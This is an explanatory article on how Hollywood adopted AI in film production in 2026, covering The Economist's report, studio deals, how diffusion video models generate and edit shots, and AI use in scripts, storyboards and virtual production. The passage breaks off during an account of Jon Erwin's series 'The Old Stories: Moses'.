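# Hollywood's use of AI in film production in 2026, and why protest has not slowed it

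## What did The Economist report, and what counts as AI in film-making?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in film-making means software that has learned from examples and helps plan, shoot or finish a film. Some of it is old and uncontroversial, such as the filters that remove speckle from dark shots. The dispute in Hollywood is mostly about generative AI, which produces new text, images, video or sound after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Generative AI was one of the grievances behind the 2023 strikes, and prominent film-makers have continued to oppose it. "Hollywood" here covers the American studios and streaming services and the productions they pay for, including those filmed abroad.

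### The article of 4 August 2026

In August 2026 the British weekly The Economist reported that the industry was adopting the technology all the same. The main claim of *Hollywood is entering its AI era* is that AI is "quietly playing a growing role in every aspect of film-making", including script work, planning shoots, creating shots and editing. The article also reports little evidence so far of AI replacing the stars. It is favourable to the technology, and ends with George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, likening opponents of generative AI to early critics of the car, who complained that it was less safe than a horse and cart.

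The most concrete facts in the article are about deals. In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI production company led by Ben Affleck, for almost $600m. In June Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, invested about $75m in the studio A24 as part of a partnership to develop film-making tools. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters such as Mickey Mouse to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its video generator Sora, but the deal collapsed the following March when OpenAI shut Sora down. Deals like these are better evidence of what executives expect of AI than of how much AI is in the films now on release.

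The Economist relies on companies' own reports for evidence of how AI is actually used. The largest figure comes from Netflix, which reported about 300 titles made with some use of AI in 2026. Its co-chief, Ted Sarandos, said that 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in the documentary series *The American Experiment* took half the time and cost half as much as other options. The article cites no independent check of either claim.

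Most of the people The Economist interviewed make or sell AI work. They include Jon Erwin, a director who calls the technology "creatively addictive", Eline Van der Velden, who created the AI actor Tilly Norwood, and an executive at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to many of the big studios. Alexandra Shannon works for Creative Artists Agency, which represents many stars. She said that clients who worried in 2023 about protecting their faces and voices are now excited by the opportunities, provided they are asked for consent and given controls and compensation. The article quotes opponents mainly from their public remarks. Kane Parsons, who directed A24's hit *Backrooms*, said he would make AI "disappear" if he could, and Christopher Nolan has called it a Trojan Horse. The article quotes no union official and nobody from a visual-effects company.

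Film-makers have talked openly about using AI on individual productions, including Erwin's *Young Washington* and the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. Such openness can provoke a backlash. Amazon MGM approved the AI-supported animated series *Punky Duck* in May, and its director abandoned it two days later after receiving death threats.

These examples are real and varied, but they don't show how common AI is in film-making. The article contains no survey of film-makers, no count across studios and no comparable figure for an earlier year, so it supports the word "growing" only with individual cases. Its only calculation that spans several companies is about viewing. The television producer Evan Shapiro found that people aged 13 to 54 in America and seven other major markets now spend more time on YouTube than on everything that Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros Discovery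 produce. That helps explain why studios want cheaper and faster methods, but it doesn't show how often they use AI. Better numbers may be hard to get. Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment, told The Economist that many studios take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach.

Other sources support parts of The Economist's account. *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, from the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, confirms that OpenAI closed Sora. It also confirms the dispute The Economist describes over a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The news agency AFP described much the same trend two weeks earlier in *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), published by eNCA. But AFP reported that studios were weaving AI into productions "more and more openly", while The Economist reported that they were doing it quietly. Both can be right, since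 a studio may announce a partnership with an AI company without disclosing which shots in its films came from it.

Other outlets soon republished or summarized the article, so these versions all rest on the same reporting. The Nightly, in Australia, carried the full text. In India, Hindustan Times' *Hollywood is entering its AI era* (2026) kept the original headline and subheading and added a picture of the late actor Val Kilmer, whom the makers of *As Deep As The Grave* had recreated with AI. For the Swedish site Dagens PS, Stenlund (2026) summarized the article in *Hollywood har gått in i AI-eran*, crediting The Economist but opening more bluntly, with the statement that the protests have no bite. In a summary published by the Russian site Profile.ru on 9 August, *Голливуд негласно внедряет ИИ-технологии в производство фильмов, утверждает The Economist*, Галкин (2026) misdated the strikes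 to "last year", which would be 2025. They took place in 2023, as The Economist wrote, and Fortune (2023) reported the end of the writers' 148-day walkout that September.

### How a film gets made, and who pays whom

Film-makers divide their work into three stages. Stephen Follows, who researches the film business, describes pre-production as building a team and planning the shoot, production as the shoot itself, and post-production as editing, visual effects, sound design and music. He puts development, which produces the final script, before all three. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming and combine with the camera footage. The Economist's phrase "every aspect" means that AI has a part in each of these stages, though not necessarily an equal one.

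Studios finance films and bring them to audiences, and streaming services do the same for their subscribers. The two now overlap. In a filing to the White House science office, the Motion Picture Association (2025) listed seven members: Amazon, Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Amazon owns a studio, runs a streaming service and sells cloud computing. Studios send much of their effects work to outside companies known as VFX houses, so AI can enter a film through a contractor's software as easily as through the studio's own. Netflix's guidance on generative AI covers partner vendors as well as its own productions, TVBEurope reported.

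The guilds are Hollywood's main unions. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, and IATSE represents crews, including animators through its Animation Guild. *Generative AI in Movies and TV*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, records that the writers and the actors each ratified new agreements in the autumn of 2023. They negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which, as the lawyer Susan Abramovitch explains, bargains on behalf of the production companies. The AMPTP is easily confused with the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies governments and does not negotiate wages.

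A film's budget has a line through it, literally so on the summary page that producers show investors. Above the line stand the writers, producers, director and top few actors. Below it stands everyone and everything else that the shoot needs. Follows, in *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, worked through 107 budgets, from micro-budget films to studio blockbusters, and sorted the costs into four groups. The ranges run across budget sizes:

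| Part of the budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Leading talent (above the line) | 16–26% |
| Filming (below the line) | 56–74% |
| Post-production | 7–13% |
| Insurance, finance, legal and other costs | 1–8% |

Leading talent takes just under a quarter of the budget on films costing less than $50m and a smaller share on the biggest films, where filming costs approach three-quarters of the total. California's film tax credit also distinguishes between these kinds of spending. According to SHOOTonline, it applies to the wages of below-the-line workers and payments to vendors in the state, but not to what a production pays its writers, directors, actors and producers.

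These shares also limit what any one tool can save. Post-production typically takes 7% to 9% of the budget on films costing more than $5m, so software that halved post-production costs would cut the total by about 4%. Bigger savings have to come from the shoot, by doing without a location, a set or a day of filming. These figures are rough. Follows drew them from leaked budgets and industry contacts, and found that producers sort costs differently within the main groups. Budgets also leave out any share of the profits that stars receive later. The payments that budgets do show can be misleading too. M. Night Shyamalan received just over $10m for *The Village*, of which only $233,384 was for directing; most of the rest was for the rights to his script.

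### Three things that people call AI

In August, The Ankler's *First Look* (2026) published a paper from a group around the producer Kathleen Kennedy, with the fair complaint that "one acronym is doing too much work." In film-making, "AI" covers at least three kinds of software, which differ in how much of the finished picture they generate.

Older machine learning is built into the programs that editors and effects artists use every day. Cameras record random speckle in dim light, and noise-removal tools trained to tell speckle from detail take it out. Other tools track an object from frame to frame so that an artist can attach something to it, trace an actor's outline to separate the actor from the background, or increase the resolution of old footage. A useful test from the Kennedy group's paper is that such jobs generally have "a defined correct answer". An artist can see, for example,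 whether the software traced the actor's outline correctly. Most productions have used such tools without thinking to mention AI.

Generative tools can also alter real footage. For *Young Washington*, Erwin used AI to superimpose a raging torrent on footage of a real 50-foot trench, which spared the actors a potentially dangerous stunt. There is no single correct way for the water to look, so somebody has to choose among the versions the software can produce.

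In full generation, software creates a scene without any original footage. Van der Velden showed The Economist's reporter how to make a ten-second clip of British police arresting Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer, in the street. The software took four minutes. Van der Velden estimated that shooting the scene on location would have taken half a day, but said a professional clip would need more takes with the software.

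The boundaries between the three categories are unclear. The Kennedy group's paper groups removing a safety wire from a stunt shot with noise removal, but the software has to invent the strip of background that the wire hid. Upscaling can also add detail that the camera never caught. It is reasonable to treat both as older tools because the additions are small and support a picture that somebody actually shot, but that is a judgment about how much the software invents.

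The writers' contract distinguishes only between generative and traditional AI. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that the 2023 agreement defines generative AI as a kind of AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content", while "traditional AI" includes the technologies used in computer imagery and VFX. Erwin's torrent fits both categories because it is a visual effect made by a generator. The overlap does writers little harm because, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, neither kind of AI counts as a writer under the contract. The same categories would leave many more questions open for an effects artist or an actor.

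Companies have reasons to prefer a broad or narrow definition of AI. The Motion Picture Association (2023) complained to the US Copyright Office that the office's definition of "generative AI" was potentially too broad and imprecise. In a 2025 filing, the association praised AI in general, giving as examples rough previews of scenes, colour correction, de-blurring, object removal and upscaling. In a statement to senators on the studios' behalf, the lawyer Ben Sheffner mentioned colour correction and making an actor look younger in a single sentence about what AI can do. Few people object to colour correction, but changing an actor's apparent age affects the actor's likeness and the make-up artist's job, so listing the two together makes the more contested use look routine.

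Some people in the business have proposed rating AI use on a scale instead of with a yes or no. Kaufman (2026), in *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System*, borrows a scale from the video journalist Dave Jorgenson. It runs from 1, for letting editing software transcribe speech into captions that a person then corrects, to 10, for typing a request and publishing the resulting video. Kaufman concedes that nobody has worked out what would separate a 2 from a 3. Even a precise scale would leave out whether the generated material reaches the screen. In its guidance, Netflix asks productions separately whether what they generate is temporary or part of the finished programme.

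Public claims about AI therefore need close reading. A24's horror film *Heretic* ended its 2024 credits with the statement that its makers had used no generative AI, which does not rule out automatic noise removal. The Economist dates Netflix's first use of "generative AI" in film-making to *The Eternaut* in 2025, for a collapsing building, and then reports that about 300 of the company's titles used "AI" in 2026. These figures show a rise from one title to 300 in about a year only if both count the same kind of software, and the article does not specify whether they do.

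## How do video models make or change a shot?

Most video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They can create a whole scene or change part of a real one, as when a torrent was added to a dry trench. The software behind Eline van der Velden's clip of Tilly Norwood's arrest is probably a diffusion model too, though The Economist does not name it.

### From noise to a clip

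*Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the method in detail. Alibaba released the models for anyone to download, and Netflix's researchers have since built their own tools on them.

Training needs a large collection of video clips, each with a written description. The training program takes a clip and mixes it with random noise:

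xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

In this formula, x₁ is the clean clip, stored as a long list of numbers, and x₀ is noise, an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The mixture of the two is xₜ, and t, a number between 0 and 1, sets the clip's share. At t = 0.25, the mixture is a quarter clip and three-quarters noise.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the description, but never the clean clip. From these it has to predict v = x₁ − x₀, the difference between the clip and the noise. Older diffusion models predict the noise x₀ itself. The two tasks are equivalent, because xₜ and t are known and x₀ = xₜ − t·v. A second formula, the training loss, measures how wrong the predictions are:

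L = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − v‖²

u is the network's prediction, and c is the description, converted into a sequence of 512 numerical codes. θ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. The larger Wan model has 14 billion of them. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the gap between prediction and truth at every position and adds up the results. E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t. Training adjusts θ a little at a time to reduce L.

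To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise, at t = 0. The network predicts v, and the program moves the noise a short way in that direction:

xₜ₊Δ = xₜ + Δ·u

where Δ is the size of the step. Then it repeats the process with the slightly cleaner result. Wan typically needs about 50 steps. One big step would not do, because a description such as "police arrest a woman in the street" fits countless different clips, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of them all, which is a blur. The early steps settle roughly where things are, and each later step has less left to decide. The starting noise therefore matters a great deal. With the same description and fresh noise, the software produces a different clip, which is roughly what a "take" means with these tools.

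### Why longer and sharper clips cost more

A five-second shot at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. In ordinary high definition (1080p) each frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, so the shot contains about 249 million pixels. Running 50 steps on all of them would be very expensive. A separate network, the autoencoder, therefore compresses the clip before the denoising and expands it again afterwards. Wan's autoencoder shrinks a clip by 8 in each spatial direction and by 4 in time:

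(1,920 ÷ 8) × (1,080 ÷ 8) × (120 ÷ 4) = 240 × 135 × 30 = 972,000 positions

Each position in the compressed clip holds 16 numbers, which stand for a block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames. Each pixel needs three numbers for its colour, so the clip shrinks 48-fold. (Wan handles the first frame separately, which changes the figure slightly.) The compression loses some detail, which can show in lips and lettering, among other places.

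The denoising network groups these positions into about 243,000 patches of 2 × 2, then uses an operation called attention to compare every patch with every other patch, within and across frames. This lets the model keep a policeman in the same jacket after he walks behind a car. With 243,000 patches, there are about 59 billion pairs. Doubling the length of the shot doubles the patches and quadruples the pairs. Moving from 1080p to 4K, which has four times as many pixels, multiplies the pairs by sixteen. A five-second shot in 4K would have nearly a million patches, and *Wan* reports that at a million, attention can take up 95% of the computing time in training.

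Wan's training clips lasted five seconds and had a resolution of at most 720p. The commercial models of late 2026 go well beyond that. Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds at once and can then extend the result, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). That is twice the limit of its predecessor, which set off the studios' copyright dispute with ByteDance. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, also reaches 30 seconds, and both it and its rival Vidu Q4 Preview offer 4K, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. Google's Veo models are popular in Hollywood, The Economist reports. Google's newer Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced on 5 November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less than before (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026).

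Public rankings of these models change quickly. In December 2025 the American company Runway (2025) said its Gen-4.5 model led one text-to-video ranking. By the following November Google's new model topped two others, according to DoNews' Chinese comparison of video generators, *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. A high ranking is only a partial guide for film-makers, who also need to know whether a model will put a specific coat on a specific actor at the moment they ask for.

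Most shots in a modern film last only a few seconds, so length is no longer much of an obstacle to generating one. It is harder to control what the model produces.

### Controls beyond the written prompt

*Go-with-the-Track* (Namekata, Kant and colleagues, 2026) argues that film-makers need to decide exactly what appears in a shot and how it moves, and that text prompts alone don't let them do this. Most of the researchers work at Netflix or its visual-effects group, Eyeline. The solution is conditioning, which means giving the network other inputs alongside the noise and the text prompt.

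A still image is the simplest such input. The artist makes or edits one frame, the director approves it, and the model animates it. Google's *Behind “ANCESTRA”* describes how the film's makers created shots of a baby in the womb. They fine-tuned an image generator on reference pictures to keep the baby consistent from scene to scene, then animated the resulting stills with Veo. But a still specifies only what is visible at the start of a shot, so it contains no information about a second character who walks in later.

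Movement needs a different input. In *Go-with-the-Flow*, also from Netflix and Eyeline, Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the noise itself. Normally the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. Their program calculates a video's optical flow, the path each point takes from frame to frame, and moves the noise along the same paths. They then fine-tuned CogVideoX, an openly available video model, on 4 million videos with noise treated this way, until it made objects move wherever the noise moved. The fine-tuning took 40 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and generating a clip takes no longer than before.

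To use the method, an artist can cut out a shape on a still and drag it along a path, or film a rough camera move and copy its motion. A setting from 0 to 1 blends in fresh, unrelated noise, so that the clip follows the given motion closely near 0 and ignores it near 1. For shapes dragged by hand, Burgert and colleagues typically use 0.5 to 0.7, which lets the model correct a clumsy path. In their study of 40 people, participants chose the method's results 82% of the time for dragged objects and 90% for a camera circling an object.

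*Go-with-the-Track* also controls appearance. To restyle existing footage, the software tracks up to 15,000 points through it and links each one to a point on a reference picture. For example, it might link a point on an actor's sleeve to a point on a photograph of a new costume. The model then draws the new costume moving as the original did. Because the links can begin at any frame, a person or prop can also enter halfway through the shot.

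To change only part of a picture, an artist marks the area with a mask, and the model fills it in to match the rest. Older removal tools do this well for a background, a shadow or a reflection, but they fail when the removed object was pushing or holding something. If an artist removes the middle tiles from a row of falling dominoes, the later ones still fall even though nothing hits them. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem at Netflix in *VOID*. They simulated about 6,400 pairs of scenes, one with an object or person and one without, and trained the model to turn the first into the second. Before the model edits a shot, a second AI system works out which other parts of the picture the removal would affect and extends the mask to cover them.

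Twenty-five people compared VOID's results on real footage with those of six other tools, making 125 choices. They picked VOID 64.8% of the time and Runway's commercial editor, which came second, 18.4%. VOID's developers ran this small test themselves, and people still preferred another tool's version in about a third of cases.

Video models can also change the camera's movement after the shoot. *Vista4D* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far away everything in a shot is and turns the footage into a cloud of coloured points in three-dimensional space. It then renders the cloud along a new camera path, which leaves gaps and smears. A Wan model repairs the picture, using the original footage, the rendered cloud and the camera path as extra inputs. The model has to make up anything the original camera never captured, such as the far side of a car. Its training loss has the same form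 as Wan's. People who compared six such methods chose this one for overall quality 77% of the time.

All these tools depend on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of material. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on. A production can also fine-tune a model on its own sets or cast. In *Virtually Being*, Xu, Xian and colleagues (2025) filmed two performers with rings of cameras, 75 around the face and 160 around the whole body. Each performer did three to six sequences of a few seconds each. The researchers rebuilt these in three dimensions, rendered them along many new camera paths and under different lighting, and fine-tuned a video model on the results. They filmed from so many angles because a single photograph shows only part of an actor's head, and the model has to guess the rest when the camera moves round.

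### What still goes wrong, and how artists repair it

Video models can still change a character's face from one shot to the next. Online video-makers quoted by DoNews in November 2026 complained that this happened to a lead character, that Chinese shop signs came out as gibberish, and that they had to pay for every retry. Studio crews have the same problem with faces because the model starts each shot from its own noise, and only the conditioning ties one shot to another.

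Objects can also lose their shape within a shot. Motamed and colleagues found that this happened when their model generated a new movement. After it removed a person holding a guitar, for example, the guitar bent and stretched as it fell. To fix this, they generate the shot twice. The first version usually gets the path of the fall right, so the program takes that path and moves the noise along it, as in *Go-with-the-Flow*. It then generates the shot again, and the guitar keeps its shape better.

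Artists also do a lot of repair by hand, much of it on still images before they are animated. FOOH's *Project Insights* describes a team that made stills of a documentary-style advert's narrator from one base portrait, then corrected those in which the features or clothing had changed. In *The AI Video Production Process*, the freelancer Dumoulin describes retouching images, restoring logos, breaking scenes into simpler actions and controlling continuity in the edit. Both accounts come from people selling their services, though neither makes the software look good.

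Low resolution has become less of a problem, though many research tools still work on small, short clips. Vista4D, for example, was trained mostly at 672 × 384 pixels on clips of 49 frames, about two seconds of film. A later 720p version still has only a ninth of the pixels of a 4K frame. An artist can enlarge such a shot with other software, but this can add new flaws. In November 2026 Seedance 2.5 gained a mode that avoids this step by generating 4K directly, according to 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026). The reviewer suggests settling the framing and rhythm in cheap 480p drafts first.

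Colour is harder to fix, and *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (Korem, Oumoumad and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Professional film and effects work uses files that record how much light reached the camera. White paper has a value of 1, while headlights or the sun can reach 10, 100 or thousands. A colourist who darkens such a shot can bring back the view through a window that looked pure white. But video models learn mostly from web video, which stores brightness in only 256 levels, so the paper and the sun both end up at 255. Darkening a generated shot therefore turns the window grey instead of bringing back the view.

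The researchers fixed this by putting film-style brightness values on a logarithmic scale, which brings them close to the range the autoencoder already handles. They then needed only about 300 computer-made clips to fine-tune an existing model so that it converts ordinary video into the 16-bit files effects artists use. *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026) instead uses a model to generate several exposures of every frame and a second network to merge them. With either method, the recovered highlights are plausible guesses, because the original clip contains no record of them. *Dark Matters* (2026) was still addressing the mismatch between film-style brightness and the autoencoder in November. Seedance's new 4K mode has 10-bit colour, or 1,024 levels instead of 256. This reduces visible bands in a sky and gives a colourist more room to adjust the image, but the mode uses the standard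 colour format of high-definition television, so it does not restore the missing range.

Directors are probably most frustrated by how hard it is to make small changes to a generated shot. Suppose a director likes a take but wants the policeman to turn his head half a second later. In a conventional effects shot, the policeman may be a separate layer that an artist can adjust. A generated clip has no layers, and a new prompt may change the street as well as the head. Burgert and colleagues found that rival tools, when told to rotate only a dog's head, often moved the whole dog. The newest models give directors more control. ByteDance Seed advertises edits at a chosen moment in the clip, and Google's model lets users ask for corrections over several prompts (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Where that fails, artists can mask the area and regenerate only that part, or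 generate more takes and cut the good parts together. According to *AI Filmmaking* by invideo, a company that sells such tools, the makers of a three-minute animated episode generated 164 clips, used 41, and kept only about five seconds of each 15-second clip.

### The ten-second arrest

Van der Velden compared four minutes of generating with half a day on location. Ten seconds of 1080p video at 24 frames a second would come to 240 frames and about 486,000 patches, so attention alone would need four times as much computation as it did for the five-second shot above.

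The extra takes that a professional clip would need do not by themselves cancel the software's advantage. If half a day means four hours, the software could produce 60 versions in that time. At invideo's rate of four clips generated for each one used, generating them would take 16 minutes. But this comparison leaves out the time people spend watching the takes, choosing between them, retouching the face and matching the colour to the shots on either side. invideo advises film-makers that most of the active hours go on reviewing and selecting takes. Half a day on location would also normally give the editor several angles and far more than ten seconds of footage.

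The scene was also easy for the software because it did not have to match a human actor's face or footage that a crew had already shot on the same street. A shot for a live-action film usually has to match both, and would need several of the controls described above before the first take.

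## What is AI used for before and during filming?

Many flaws that make AI-generated shots hard to use in a finished film matter much less before filming. A storyboard can have odd colours, or a face that changes from one picture to the next, and still show the crew where to put the camera. Audiences rarely see these pictures, so a production can use AI for them without anyone outside knowing. Most of the evidence therefore comes from film-makers who have chosen to discuss their use of AI, and those who have said the most have business ties to AI companies.

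The tasks before filming come in roughly this order:

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing scripts | A submitted script | A summary, a recommendation, sometimes casting ideas | The agent or producer |
| Writing | Questions, notes or draft scenes | Research, outlines, suggested text | The writer |
| Planning the shoot | The finished script | Lists of what each scene needs, then a schedule and budget | The assistant director (schedule) and line producer (budget) |
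| Concept art and storyboards | A description, sketch or reference picture | Stills of places, characters and planned shots | The director and production designer |
| Previsualisation | Stills and planned camera moves | Rough moving versions of scenes | The director and cinematographer |

### Reading and writing scripts

Agencies and producers receive far more scripts than they can read closely. They usually give each one to a script reader, often an assistant or a freelancer, who writes "coverage," a summary of the story with an opinion on whether to take it further. At the talent agency WME, agents and assistants sort submissions with an AI program called ScriptSense, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025).

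Other programs do more than summarize scripts. Callaia, from the AI company Cinelytic, turns a script into a report of 35 pages or more, with comparable films, casting suggestions and a plan for the cinema release. LAist notes weaknesses in its casting and release advice. Erik Barmack, a producer who used to work at Netflix, describes a feature that checks within minutes whether writers have followed a studio's notes. This feature helps studios supervise writers as well as sort scripts.

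One small producer, writing in The Ankler, runs about 10 scripts a week through AI and estimates that it saves three hours on each, or 1,500 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job. The estimate doesn't measure whether the decisions were any good. A wrongly rejected script is also hard to catch, because probably nobody will open it again, whereas someone will read a bad script that the software recommends.

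The number of writers who use AI themselves is harder to establish. Fortune reported that under the 2023 contract, writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't make them use it. In interviews summarized by Longreads (2025), Josh Rottenberg found screenwriters and film-makers sharply divided, with some calling AI a gimmick and others a revolution.

One test found no sign of AI drafting in well-regarded scripts. In *I Tested Whether Screenwriters Are Using AI Right Now*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Entertainment Strategy Guy tested scripts from the Black List, an annual list of unproduced screenplays that film executives like. The test counted 41 words and phrases that are overused in AI-written prose. They were no more common in scripts from the 2022 to 2024 lists than in those from 2016 to 2020. A typical script contained about ten of them, while two AI-written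 samples averaged one in the first paragraph alone.

The test has limits, most of which its author admits. It would miss writers who thoroughly rewrote an AI draft or used AI only for research, an outline or feedback, and the author thinks some professionals probably do use it for outlines and feedback. The author expected to see an effect if even a quarter of the writers were using AI, so a smaller share could go unnoticed. The newest scripts came from the 2024 list, so the result is weak evidence of how writers have used the much better models released since. Asking a chatbot to spot AI writing worked even less well. Its answers changed when the author repeated the same analysis, and it rated the 2016 scripts at least as likely to be AI-written as the 2024 ones.

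Software companies now market their products directly to writers. A program called Screenburn asks about character, story and intended format, and uses the answers to lay out a story arc. It also scores where a script is likely to keep or lose viewers. Its founders told the trade publication Deadline that more than 600 writers and five makers of microdramas, very short serials for phones, had started using the trial version. They also mentioned a well-known streaming showrunner and a British production company, but would not name either. In *AI-AI-GO!*, a furious reply to the Deadline article, the screenwriter Myers (2026) points out that 600 is tiny beside the guild's 21,000 members, and attributes the anonymity to embarrassment. Because the showrunner is unnamed, outsiders cannot check what they used the program for.

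Rumour is no better as evidence. *Did ChatGPT Help Write the Stranger Things Finale* (Jungco, Ticong and colleagues, 2026) covered online claims that grew out of a documentary about the series, but the documentary's director said she saw no AI writing in the writers' room. Some professionals almost certainly use AI as they write, but none of these accounts links it to a named film or series.

### Planning the shoot

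Before a production can set a schedule, the assistant director goes through the script and lists the actors, extras, props, vehicles and stunts each scene needs, along with its location and time of day. Crews then film scenes out of order to save money. If five scenes take place in the same kitchen, the crew will try to shoot them all in one visit.

A language model can draft these lists from the script. Turning them into a schedule is harder, because it depends on facts that are not in the script, such as when an actor is free or how long a child may legally work. Errors can also be expensive, because if a list leaves out a horse, for example, the crew may not find out until the morning of the shoot.

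There is little evidence that AI does this work. The Economist lists production planning among AI's uses, and Barmack reports that script-coverage programs now include casting and production tools. That makes sense, since the user has already uploaded the script. Some productions probably plan this way, but neither source names one.

### Concept art, storyboards and previsualisation

The evidence that filmmakers use AI to make images is much stronger. Concept art shows what a place, costume or creature should look like. Storyboards show the planned shots, usually as simple drawings, and previsualisation turns them into rough moving scenes. All three help a director explain an idea to the crew, which is the reason Martin Scorsese gives for his interest in AI.

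Martin Scorsese became a partner and adviser to Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the image generator FLUX, in 2025. The connection became public in June 2026, according to Blistein's *Absolute Cinema*. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) notes that his enthusiasm for AI seems to extend only to storyboarding. In a statement in Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, Scorsese said that he had made his own storyboards for 70 years and had recently tested FLUX on a scene. He said he can now share what he has in mind more clearly with the production designer, art designer and cinematographer, "for them to build on".

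This is firm evidence of a test on one scene, but it is less clear whether Scorsese has used FLUX on a film. Blistein's headline says that he used AI to help storyboard his next movie, but TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* says it is unclear whether he used it to prepare that film, *What Happens at Night*. The same article reports that he met the company through BroadLight Capital, an investment firm co-founded by his manager, Rick Yorn. Scorsese may be right about the software's usefulness, but his praise is a partner's endorsement on a promotional page.

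The Art Directors Guild accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped him make his films. It also objected that image generators rely on copyrighted work, likely taken without consent. Kaye (2026) explains in *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists* that the guild represents storyboard artists, concept artists, set designers and production designers. Scorsese makes his own storyboards, so the guild's storyboard artists may have lost little work in this case. Concept artists have more reason to worry, because a pencil sketch of a town settles little beyond the framing, while a generated picture also includes roofs, windows, snow and lamplight that they and the production designer would normally decide.

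Other directors give similar reasons for using AI. Eliza McNitt, who directed *ANCESTRA*, told a conference in October that the tools let her communicate much more clearly with her crew (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). Catherine Hardwicke, the director of *Twilight*, said that many directors already use AI for backdrops and previsualization (Angelo, 2026, *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival*). Hardwicke is well placed to hear what her peers are doing, but she was a juror at an AI film festival and did not name the directors. Netflix seems to use AI to visualize concepts early on, according to eNCA, which does not name any titles.

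Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist* (2024) used AI for architectural drawings and buildings in the style of its fictional architect, László Tóth, and Corbet publicly defended the choice. Jon Erwin used AI to sell Amazon the series *The Old Stories: Moses* before filming it. He wrote the script in January 2026, then made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI, and Amazon approved the series the same month, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Such a trailer shows executives the finished look far better than a script does, but it may also commit the director to images that nobody has yet worked out how to film.

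For a historical docudrama from Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, people make storyboards, find visual references for the characters and places, and decide how the shots should look. They then feed all of this into a video generator along with the script, and it makes the shots one at a time. This account comes from an unnamed source quoted in *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*.

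### How virtual production works

Film-makers have long put actors in places that don't exist by shooting them in front of a green screen and replacing the green later. The actors have nothing to look at, and the crew has to light them to match a background that may not exist yet. The lighting problem remains when AI makes the background. For the short film *MythOS*, the director, O'Neill, combined actors on a green screen with AI backgrounds. The team needed all the backgrounds ready before the shoot so that the light on the actors would match, according to Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026). Adobe sells AI tools, but this detail does little to promote them.

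Virtual production replaces the green screen with large LED screens that show the background during filming. Usually, a computer stores a three-dimensional model of the setting, sensors track the camera, and the program keeps redrawing the background to match the camera's position. When the camera moves sideways, a nearby rock shifts more than a distant mountain, as it would on location. The screens also light the actors and reflect in armour or glass.

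Disney's *The Mandalorian* made the method famous in 2019. Its drawback is that much of the effects work has to happen before the shoot. According to the Miami Herald, a virtual art department spent months designing the places, then loaded them onto the screens on the day of filming. By then it was too late to build a different setting if the director wanted one.

Generative AI could remove much of that delay. Erwin told the Miami Herald that his team can create digital scenery in three or four days instead of ten weeks, or generate the surroundings while shooting. According to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, a crew can change the time of day or add background characters almost in real time.

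Most video generators produce flat pictures, not three-dimensional models. A flat picture works well for a distant view or a still camera, but when the camera moves, a nearby rock and the mountain behind it won't shift by different amounts, as they would in a real landscape. Software can estimate depth from a picture and fill in what is missing, as some of Netflix's research tools do. Neither the Miami Herald nor TheWrap explains how Erwin's team handles camera movement.

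### "The Old Stories: Moses"

Erwin is the most detailed public source on AI during filming, but he also sells AI filming services through Innovative Dreams, which he runs. His company Wonder Project launched Innovative Dreams with the AI company Luma in April 2026, with backing from Amazon Web Services. Innovative Dreams has a virtual production stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, and plans to offer its services to other studios and train film-makers. In the launch announcement, Luma (2026) calls the method "Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking" and names *Moses* as the first project to use it.

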